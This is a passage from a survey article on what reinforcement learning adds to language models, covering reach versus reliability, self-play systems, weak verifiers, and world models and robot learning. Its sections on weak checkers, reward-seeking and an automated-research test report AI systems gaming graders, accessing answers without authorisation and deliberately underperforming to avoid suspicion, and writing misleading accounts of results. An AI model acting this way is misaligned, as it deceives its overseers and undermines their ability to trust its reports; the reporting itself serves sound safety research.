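With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models could write more. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that limit and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

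For 16 of the 20 trained models, the starting model finished at least 93% of its physics attempts within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added only 0.2 points. Across all 20 models, reach averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

#### A few decisions in each answer

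The gain in reliability may come from a small number of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They let the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token, which happened at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

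Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Each choice affects everything the base model writes next, so changing 4% of tokens can change the whole solution. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so a model can seemingly make the useful decisions without losing all the diversity that training removes.

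#### How far to trust the low figure for reach

A model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it solves occasionally. For four of the starting models, Yang found 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Given 56 more attempts at each, the starting models solved 87 of them. In all, Yang checked 144 such problems and judged that five showed a real difference in physics. Two of the five came from ProRL v2, but among the models whose training length was known, longer training was not associated with going further beyond the starting model's abilities.

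The definition of reach tends to lower the figure in two ways. It subtracts lost abilities from new ones, so a model that gained ten problems and lost ten others would score zero. It also excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Yang counts gains on those problems as finishing or reliability, though the starting model never solved them. If those problems counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would rise to 6.7 points.

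Yang worked alone and relied on a language model for much of the reading. The study covers released models of up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Four of the five models with 7 billion parameters or more had greater reach than any smaller one, although some of that advantage came from how they formatted their answers. Reach might grow with size, but five models are too few to be sure.

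Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics to test whether practice on some problems improves performance on others. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve performance on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set. Yang then helped the model set up the physics, using hints, worked solutions and other methods, and found no clear benefit on new problems beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they don't show what longer training can achieve.

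### How a new strategy can emerge

It is hard to tell whether a strategy is new to a model pretrained on trillions of words, because nobody can search all of its training data for every variation. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on artificial rules for rewriting strings of letters.

In pretraining, the model saw only single steps, each applying a rule such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a target letter using at most 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if the output had the right format and ended in that letter. The step-by-step solution just fits the token limit at the first of five difficulty levels, and exceeds it by one more step at each higher level.

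With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved ten of the 16 problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third, and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on only the three easiest levels, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The model did this by combining steps. For example, it learned to go straight from "bae" to "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". It also learned to apply two separate rules at once. These shortcuts were rare at first. Training initially strengthened the single steps, then combined steps became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps by about iteration 12,500. The model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier rather than relying on a new lucky guess each time.

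Abdulsalam and colleagues compared group-relative training with a simpler method that trains the model to copy successful attempts. Copying improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, because a successful attempt may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and copying the attempt makes that step more likely. Group-relative training also uses the failures. If an invalid step appears in one of two successful attempts and in five of six failed ones, training makes it less likely because it is more common among the failures.

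The experiment shows a way to overcome the exploration limit. The model could already solve 60% of the problems in its training mix, and these supplied the early rewards. Learning from them then let it solve harder problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found the main effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, when it learned to simplify logical circuits. Its shortcuts worked with new variable names and on one type of problem that training had never required. In both cases, however, the new strategies consisted of steps that the model already knew.

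### Asking models to discover a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. This task is closer to original research than a competition problem, which has an answer that somebody already knows. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to run experiments and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

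GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training considerably. The figure was 15% after Epoch accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements from outside the task's scope. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a result look better, and their write-ups were misleading about what they had achieved.

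Two newer models probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from prior knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Neither model matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

This experiment shows that access to experimental results is not enough for a strong model to make a discovery. One reason may be another form of the exploration limit. A training run takes far more computation than checking a short program or proof, so a model can try relatively few ideas, and noise makes it hard to tell which of them worked. The experiment can't show what reinforcement learning adds, because it uses only one human invention and doesn't compare a trained model with its base model.

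### What would reconcile the results

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. In the letter-rewriting experiment, the pretrained model's ordinary solutions to the harder problems did not fit in 256 tokens. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of those problems. Yang's method would probably classify the trained model's success as finishing, while Abdulsalam and colleagues describe it as an expansion of what the model can do. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the trained model had learned valid shortcuts it had never seen, but the problems may have been solvable without them.

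Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so even a poor base model could solve any problem with unlimited attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful if a checker can pick out the success, but nearly useless to someone who asks once and can't tell whether the answer is right.

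The base model affects how much is left to learn. A model that knows the necessary steps but rarely combines them has a lot to gain. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that how they organised pretraining influenced which strategies emerged later. A distilled model may already combine most of the steps it needs, which could explain the low reach of the models Yang tested. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the coding models that Wen and colleagues tested also started from a distilled model and still learned to solve more problems.

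Longer training has had opposite effects in different studies, perhaps because the training problems differed. Training for hundreds of steps on the same 2,000 problems reduced the range of problems that Yue and colleagues' model could solve. In the letter-rewriting experiment, the shortcuts became common only after thousands of iterations, so a researcher who stopped early would have seen only existing skills getting stronger. An iteration for a tiny model is not comparable to a training step for a large one, but both results suggest recording the variety of problems along with the length of training.

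The choice of task matters because some answers are easy to guess and some abilities are easy to build from smaller ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and that Lean checked, is clearly new. But without tests of Claude's base model, we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

A more decisive experiment would train one model for a long time on varied problems and compare it with its base model at several points during training. Both models would need thousands of attempts at each problem, with enough tokens to finish each attempt, and the researchers would need to check the reasoning as well as the answers. They would also need to check whether the trained model begins to occasionally solve problems that the base model never solved. If it does, each round of training gives the next one new successes to reinforce. If training only makes existing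 successes more reliable, improvement will stop once the model can repeat them consistently.

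## What happens when the checker is weak or is the model itself

Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever the checker accepts, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem. Ten solve it, 20 pass only by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and 970 fail. If training raises the probability of all 30 passing attempts in the same proportion until every attempt passes, the measured success rate rises from 3% to 100%, but the true rate rises only from 1% to 33%.

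The real outcome could be worse, because a trick such as reading the expected answers from a file may work on thousands of problems, while a correct solution usually works on only one. Training would then reinforce the trick far more often.

False rewards also become more common as problems get harder. If a fraction p of attempts are correct and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction f of the incorrect ones, then

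false share of rewards = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

In the example, f is about 2%. If half the attempts had been correct, only about 2% of the same checker's rewards would have been false. Tests that work well on easy problems can therefore give a much larger share of false rewards on hard ones. Lean largely avoids this problem because it almost never accepts a false proof.

Leading systems do game their rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one, the model found a hidden grading file in its sandbox that searched for a particular piece of code, so it added that code to a program that had no use for it. The researchers chose striking examples, which show that this happens but not how often. They also cite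 Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who looked only for implausibly high scores would have missed this.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Many questions come with no tests or answer key. Trainers can instead use a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is treated as correct. They can also reward the model for being confident, measured as low uncertainty. A model that gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10% has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so it earns a higher reward even if the 90% is on the wrong answer.

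Voting works when a model's mistakes are scattered and its correct answers agree, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model makes ten attempts to work out how a price changes when a shop raises it by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. Four attempts give "unchanged", three give the correct answer, "4% lower", and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks "unchanged", so the group-relative formula gives each of those four attempts an advantage of +1.22 and each of the other six, including the three correct ones, −0.82. Training on these advantages makes the mistake more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Once all ten attempts agree on it, every advantage is zero and the training can't correct the error.

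Adding more attempts to the vote makes this worse, because voting removes random errors but makes a shared error look certain. If each attempt has a 40% chance of giving that wrong answer and a 30% chance of giving the right one, the right answer still wins about 28% of votes among ten attempts by luck. With 1,000 attempts, it wins fewer than one vote in 10,000.

### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a self-play system on majority votes. *Absolute Zero* relies on Python for its answers, whereas R-Zero has no outside checker. It makes two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If a share s of the answers match the commonest one, the Challenger earns

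reward = 1 − 2|s − ½| − repetition penalty

A question scores 1 before the penalty if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The penalty is the share of questions in the batch with similar wording.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions, treating the most common answer to each as correct. The filter would keep the question about the shop's price, because four answers agreed.

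A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model improved for three rounds and declined in the fourth. To measure label accuracy, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Round | Labels that were correct | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 46.5 |

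Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. The Solver could learn from the vote because the vote was much more accurate than a single attempt. In the first round, 79% of the labels were right, while the base model got 48% of the same questions right in one try. By the third round, 63% of the labels were right, and the Solver that supplied them scored 45%.

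Smaller models peaked sooner. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored best after one round and the 1.7-billion-parameter model after two, although all three sizes still scored higher after four rounds than at the start. Practice on maths also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks from 26.3 to 31.2, a gain of 4.8 points, although the paper's abstract gives 7.54.

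*AERO* (2026) found a steeper decline with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By the fifth round, only 35% of majority-vote labels were correct. The paper's own method, in which the model corrects its answers independently before comparing them, produced more accurate labels in every round, but their accuracy also fell as the problems became harder.

The decline seems to result from R-Zero's design. R-Zero rewards questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, because the Solver can learn the most from them, but its majority vote is also least reliable on those questions. A Python interpreter, by contrast, is just as reliable on questions that are hard for the model.

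### Why self-play stagnates

A self-play system can also run out of useful questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a measure of the variety of wording in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps of an R-Zero run. The measure then rose again, but only because the questions had become much longer, and longer text contains more distinct pairs of words. The questions also got harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length and regard as reward gaming by the Challenger.

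Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play loops stall when they produce more data but no more information that the model can learn. They measure this information with epiplexity, which is low both for trivial problems and for problems so hard that they look like noise. Useful problems lie between these extremes, and which problems are useful changes as the model improves.

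A proposer can write problems that are too easy or too hard. Liu and colleagues cite reports that the proposer in *Absolute Zero* tends to write programs that just return their input, and that other proposers drift towards unsolvable problems. The solver usually gets stronger during training, but nothing ensures that the proposer improves with it.

To test this, Liu and colleagues measured the epiplexity of programming tasks like those in *Absolute Zero*. Writing a program from examples contained much more learnable structure than predicting a program's output or finding its input. Stronger proposers generally produced richer tasks. Over several rounds of self-play, however, the measured information fluctuated instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns. These small diagnostic experiments illustrate the theory but are only a weak test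 of it.

Liu and colleagues propose three remedies:

- The improved solver should help to update the proposer and the verifier. For example, it could write good solutions first and then turn them into questions.
- The model should get more parameters or more reasoning time as the problems become richer.
- The system should look for outside documents and other sources that match its current weaknesses.

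The last of these has the clearest theoretical basis, because a closed loop cannot gain information about the world. There is also some evidence for it. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a geospatial reasoning model without labels. On a fixed set of queries, its test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds, then nearly levelled off. When the researchers instead kept doubling the pool of data, the model kept improving. But the remedy is hard to automate, because the model has to identify and request the information it lacks. Liu and colleagues also accept that epiplexity is a new measure that few others have validated, and that their first remedy currently works only where answers are easy to check.

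#### What a little human data changes

Yu and colleagues added a small amount of human data to R-Zero. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The Challenger sees zero to five of these examples before writing each question. The Solver trains on both the human questions and the Challenger's, with extra weight on the human ones, and concentrates on questions of medium difficulty.

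The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of maths and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full WebInstruct collection.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human data, the larger model scored slightly higher than with all of it, while the smaller model scored 3.6 points lower. The human examples also kept the invented questions varied and stopped them from growing longer, which may matter more in a long training run than the immediate gain of one to three points. However, most of the improvement over the base model came from R-Zero's self-play, so human data mattered more for keeping the process on course than for starting it.

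The Solver in *R-Few* trained for only 100 steps, so the paper does not show that a small human contribution keeps self-play stable indefinitely. But *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) also found that a little labelled data can prevent the usual decline. Its model started from a small labelled set and then labelled further problems itself. Over three rounds, its labels became more accurate even as it selected harder problems. The model took these problems from an existing pool rather than writing them, so it could not drift towards badly posed questions of its own.

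### Extending self-play to open-ended tasks

Majority voting doesn't work for a request such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding", because ten good answers would all be different. A language model could judge the answers instead, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replaced the judge with hints. A Proposer writes a request and a hint about how to answer it well. A Generator answers once without the hint. The Proposer's main reward, called Hint-δ, measures how much the hint changes the probability that the Generator gives to its own answer:

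δ = average over tokens of [log p(token without the hint) − log p(token with the hint)]

If the Generator gave a token a probability of 50% without the hint and 25% with it, that token contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A hint changes little if it is useless or contains only information the Generator already had, so δ stays near zero. The Generator then answers again with the hint, and training teaches it to prefer this second answer even without the hint.

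A misleading hint can also score highly, because δ measures whether a hint changes the answer, not whether it improves it. The researchers prove that the method works in an idealised setting, but the guarantee weakens as more pairs are wrongly ordered. In practice, they discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give away the answer.

The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average of seven scores for chat, following instructions and maths rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered the same averages to 32.59 and 40.89. It made the Qwen model better at competition maths but worse at chat and following instructions, so a narrow reward can damage abilities it doesn't measure.

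#### J-Zero

In the system described by Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, the judge learns too. A Challenger tries to write tasks that the Solver answers badly, a Solver tries to answer them well, and a Judge scores the answers. If the Judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the better answer comes from the Solver and the worse one from the Challenger, which has had no practice at answering. In the other, the better answer combines solutions to several smaller parts of the task, and the worse one is the Solver's attempt at the whole task at once. The Judge minimises

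loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

To test these assumptions, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. Its agreement with the first kind of label started at 88% and fell to about 66%. Its agreement with the second kind was only 21% in the first round, stayed below half until the fourth, and then reached 70% to 80%. Most labels of the second kind were therefore wrong in the early rounds, but training still worked, probably because the first kind was reliable during those rounds.

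A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds in the same comparison. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on checkable tasks and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. When the Judge did not learn, improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and the final scores were 52.7 and 16.4.

J-Zero is the best evidence so far that self-play can continue without a fixed checker, but calling it "zero data" is misleading because its Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on human preferences. Even when frozen, this Judge produced about four fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three fifths of the gain on open-ended ones. R-Zero and G-Zero did not use such a reward model. Yang and colleagues warn that when a model, its tasks and its evaluator all adapt to one another, they can appear to improve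 together while performance on independent tests stagnates. J-Zero's benchmark scores are evidence against this over ten rounds, but they don't show what would happen over a hundred.

### What carries over from checkable tasks

Developers could avoid weak judges if practice on maths and code made models better at everything else. Simply comparing maths training with chat training can't show whether it does, because they differ in both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts at a time, using either a verifier that compares the final answer with a reference or a Skywork reward model that scores the whole response.

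| Prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
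| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths with a verifier improved chat performance, but much less than chat training did. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner, which used 46 times as many prompts and a similar verifier, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. A verifier gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a confusing one if both end in the right number, so it doesn't train the model to explain well.

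Training on chat prompts, without reference answers, improved maths and code about as much as training on maths did, except on the hardest competition problems. Even about 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. That seems too little practice to teach much new mathematics, which supports the view that this kind of training largely brings out abilities the base model already had.

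Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, assigned the chat scores. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the maths-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the size of the gains depends on the judge.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Yin and colleagues' results suggest one cause, which is that a verifier improves open-ended work only up to a point. A reward model improved it further, but that model had learned from human preferences. The gap therefore seems to come more from a shortage of good rewards that don't come from people than from a limit on what models can learn.

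### Learning to please the grader

A model can learn to base its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does this. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers did not put this information in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and respond with whatever it thought the evaluators wanted.

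Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version of o3 from late in the capabilities-focused run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A second experiment suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any document it read. The researchers gave the grader and other authorities, such as users, conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader on average, although the trend varied between evaluations. When neither authority was a grader, the model's behaviour changed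 comparatively little over training.

Learning to game rewards seems to strengthen a model's tendency to do what the grader prefers. The researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. These results don't show how released models behave, because the o3 versions had no safety training.

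A more accurate checker would not necessarily solve this problem. It would remove the reward for cheating, but a model that works out what the grader rewards would still get full marks, as would one that aims to do the task properly. Training can't separate them if they always act the same way. The grader-focused strategy also has the advantage of applying to every task that has a grader.

Van der Weij and colleagues develop this idea mathematically in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. One reason is that a model with a million attempts in one environment can master that environment's particular skills, but with one attempt in each of a million environments, only habits that help in most of them get much reinforcement.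 If the prediction is right, giving a model more varied tasks to keep it from stagnating could also make it more likely to seek reward.

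## Learning from sensors, robots and vehicles

A thermometer's reading depends on the air around it, not on what a model predicts or a rater prefers. Sensors can therefore correct mistakes that a majority vote would reinforce. They also provide facts about the physical world that a system couldn't work out by reasoning alone. A system can use sensor readings in two different ways.

A model can learn from a sensor by predicting its next reading and then comparing the prediction with the actual reading. If the model forecasts 18°C for noon and the thermometer then shows 21°C, the forecast was 3 degrees too low. Training reduces this error much as pretraining reduces a language model's error on the next token. Nobody has to label the data, and the sensor keeps providing new readings to train on for as long as it works.

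When a system learns to act, somebody has to turn its sensor readings into a reward. A heating controller that turns up the boiler and measures 21°C still has no score for that action, because the temperature doesn't show whether the people in the room are comfortable. A simple rule might work here, such as subtracting a point for each degree away from 20°C. It is much harder to write a rule that determines from the pixels of a camera image whether a shirt is properly folded.

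### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting is the strongest case of learning from measurements. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model, published in Nature in August, that predicts the path, strength and wind extent of tropical cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that takes about a decade at the pace of the last 20 years.

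The model takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state a little later, and uses that prediction as its next starting point, up to 15 days ahead. Repeating the process with some randomness gives many scenarios for each storm. The system produced 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number matters for rare events. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, none of the 50 scenarios will show it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), but a set of 1,000 will almost never miss it.

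The model also did well in the 2026 season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September it had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts. However, the Atlantic result is based on few storms. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports that the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, compared with 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

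#### The physics behind the training data

The model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data, but these were not raw instrument readings. They came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so the centre runs a forecasting model based on the physics of the atmosphere and corrects it wherever it has measurements. For a single temperature, the correction amounts to

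estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the physics model forecasts 14°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 18°C. K, the weight given to the thermometer, is calculated from the squared errors as 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the estimate is 17.2°C. Far from any instrument, the estimate is mostly the physics model's forecast. A network that trains on ERA5 therefore learns partly from measurements and partly from equations that people wrote.

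Google DeepMind also used expert-curated records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Such records depend on human judgement about where a storm's centre was and how strong its winds were.

This human work did not cap the model's accuracy. The model's forecasts beat those of leading physics models, even though a physics model helped produce its training data. This is possible because the data also includes the measurements that corrected the physics model's mistakes.

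### World models

A weather forecaster can learn just by watching, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. A robot, however, needs to predict what will happen if it moves its arm one way or another. A model that predicts the effects of actions is called a world model.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a world model at Meta in two stages. They began by hiding parts of video clips and training a network to fill them in. The network predicts a summary of the missing parts instead of their pixels. An encoder E turns video into lists of numbers that represent its content, and a predictor P estimates the numbers for the hidden parts from the visible ones. For a clip y with visible part x, training minimises

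loss = ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over only the hidden parts. Predicting summaries lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and focus on things like the path of a moving object.

In the next stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's position in each frame. The predictor estimates what the next frame will contain if the arm makes a given movement. Its training used no rewards and no labels showing which recorded attempts had succeeded.

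To make the robot do something, a person supplies a photograph of the result, such as a cup in a new place. The program then looks for a movement a that minimises

distance to goal = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z represents the current camera image, z_goal the photograph, and s the arm's position. It tries 800 random movements in the world model, samples new ones close to the best of them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. Planning each movement took 16 seconds. With a rival world model that generates video, it took four minutes.

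Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each lab. The arm always reached its target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts, but for this task people also supplied photographs of two intermediate steps. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

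#### Who made the video

Almost all of the video came from people. The first stage used more than a million hours, nearly all from YouTube. About two in five of the training clips came from tutorials. For the largest collection, the researchers used software to select scenes resembling those in smaller datasets of human activities. The robot footage came from people operating the arm by remote control.

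Meta could fairly describe V-JEPA 2's training as self-supervised, because nobody labelled the videos for it. But somebody decided where to point each camera, and the people in the tutorials were showing viewers how to do things. A video about changing a tyre is a human example in much the same way as written instructions are. People would have less influence on footage from a camera fixed to a lamp post, but a model would probably learn much less from it, since most of the time nothing would happen.

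#### What more computation adds

Meta has since improved both parts of the system. The newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, learned from 163 million images and videos and raised the grasping success rate by 20%, according to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). Earlier models had misjudged depth and closed the gripper too soon.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on top of this encoder, using 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 482 hours from a simulator. Given only a photograph of the final result, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one, and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. The last figure is not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's 80%, because V-JEPA 2 was also given intermediate photographs.

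The models' prediction error L fell with the amount of computation C according to

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the floor that the error approaches and A, α and γ are constants. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the largest models were already close to the floor for their data and method, so more computation alone would bring little. Better training can lower the floor, however. When they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, the floor fell and the models became much better at planning.

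Some skills needed far more computation than others. In simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ calculations and began to find a way around obstacles at about 10²¹. None could push an object towards a target before about 10²². The arm's own movement is probably easiest to learn because it appears in every recording, while contact with a particular kind of object is much rarer.

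### Practising on a real robot

Reinforcement learning on a physical robot repeats four steps: the robot attempts a task, a person or program determines whether it succeeded, the scene is reset, and an algorithm updates the robot's control program. The last three steps are automatic in a code sandbox, but with a robot, a person often has to judge the result and put the objects back.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoided most of that work. Their system, FIND, controls a robot arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. It practises eight tasks that form four opposite pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. One task can start where another ends, so the system can usually continue without a reset.

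1. A general-purpose language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, receives a camera image and identifies which tasks are currently possible. The system chooses among them at random, giving each a weight of 1 minus its recent success rate. If three tasks have success rates of 90%, 50% and 40%, it chooses them 8%, 42% and 50% of the time.
2. The robot attempts the task. A model called π0.5 turns the camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a small extra network proposes a correction to each movement.
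3. GPT-5.6 Terra compares photographs from before and after the attempt and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. Training updates the small network, along with a critic that estimates how promising each movement is. π0.5 itself does not change.

The critic also protects the robot from bad corrections. If Q is its estimate and δ a fixed margin, the robot uses a correction only when

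Q(corrected movement) − Q(original movement) > δ

Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in separate tests. In one typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours. People had to step in 30 times, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, seems to have been reliable. It agreed with human labels on all 100 pairs of photographs in a test, although a judge with a 3% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Its estimate of the final success rate, 70.4%, was also close to the human one. This suggests that the robot had not learned to fool the judge, though that would be a serious risk in a longer run.

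FIND still needed a lot of human data. Fang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, 400 in all, and used them both to prepare π0.5 and to train the correction network. People also chose the eight tasks, and the judge was trained on human text and images. The method requires tasks that can be undone, so it would not work for a task like cracking eggs.

#### Shirts, boxes and espresso

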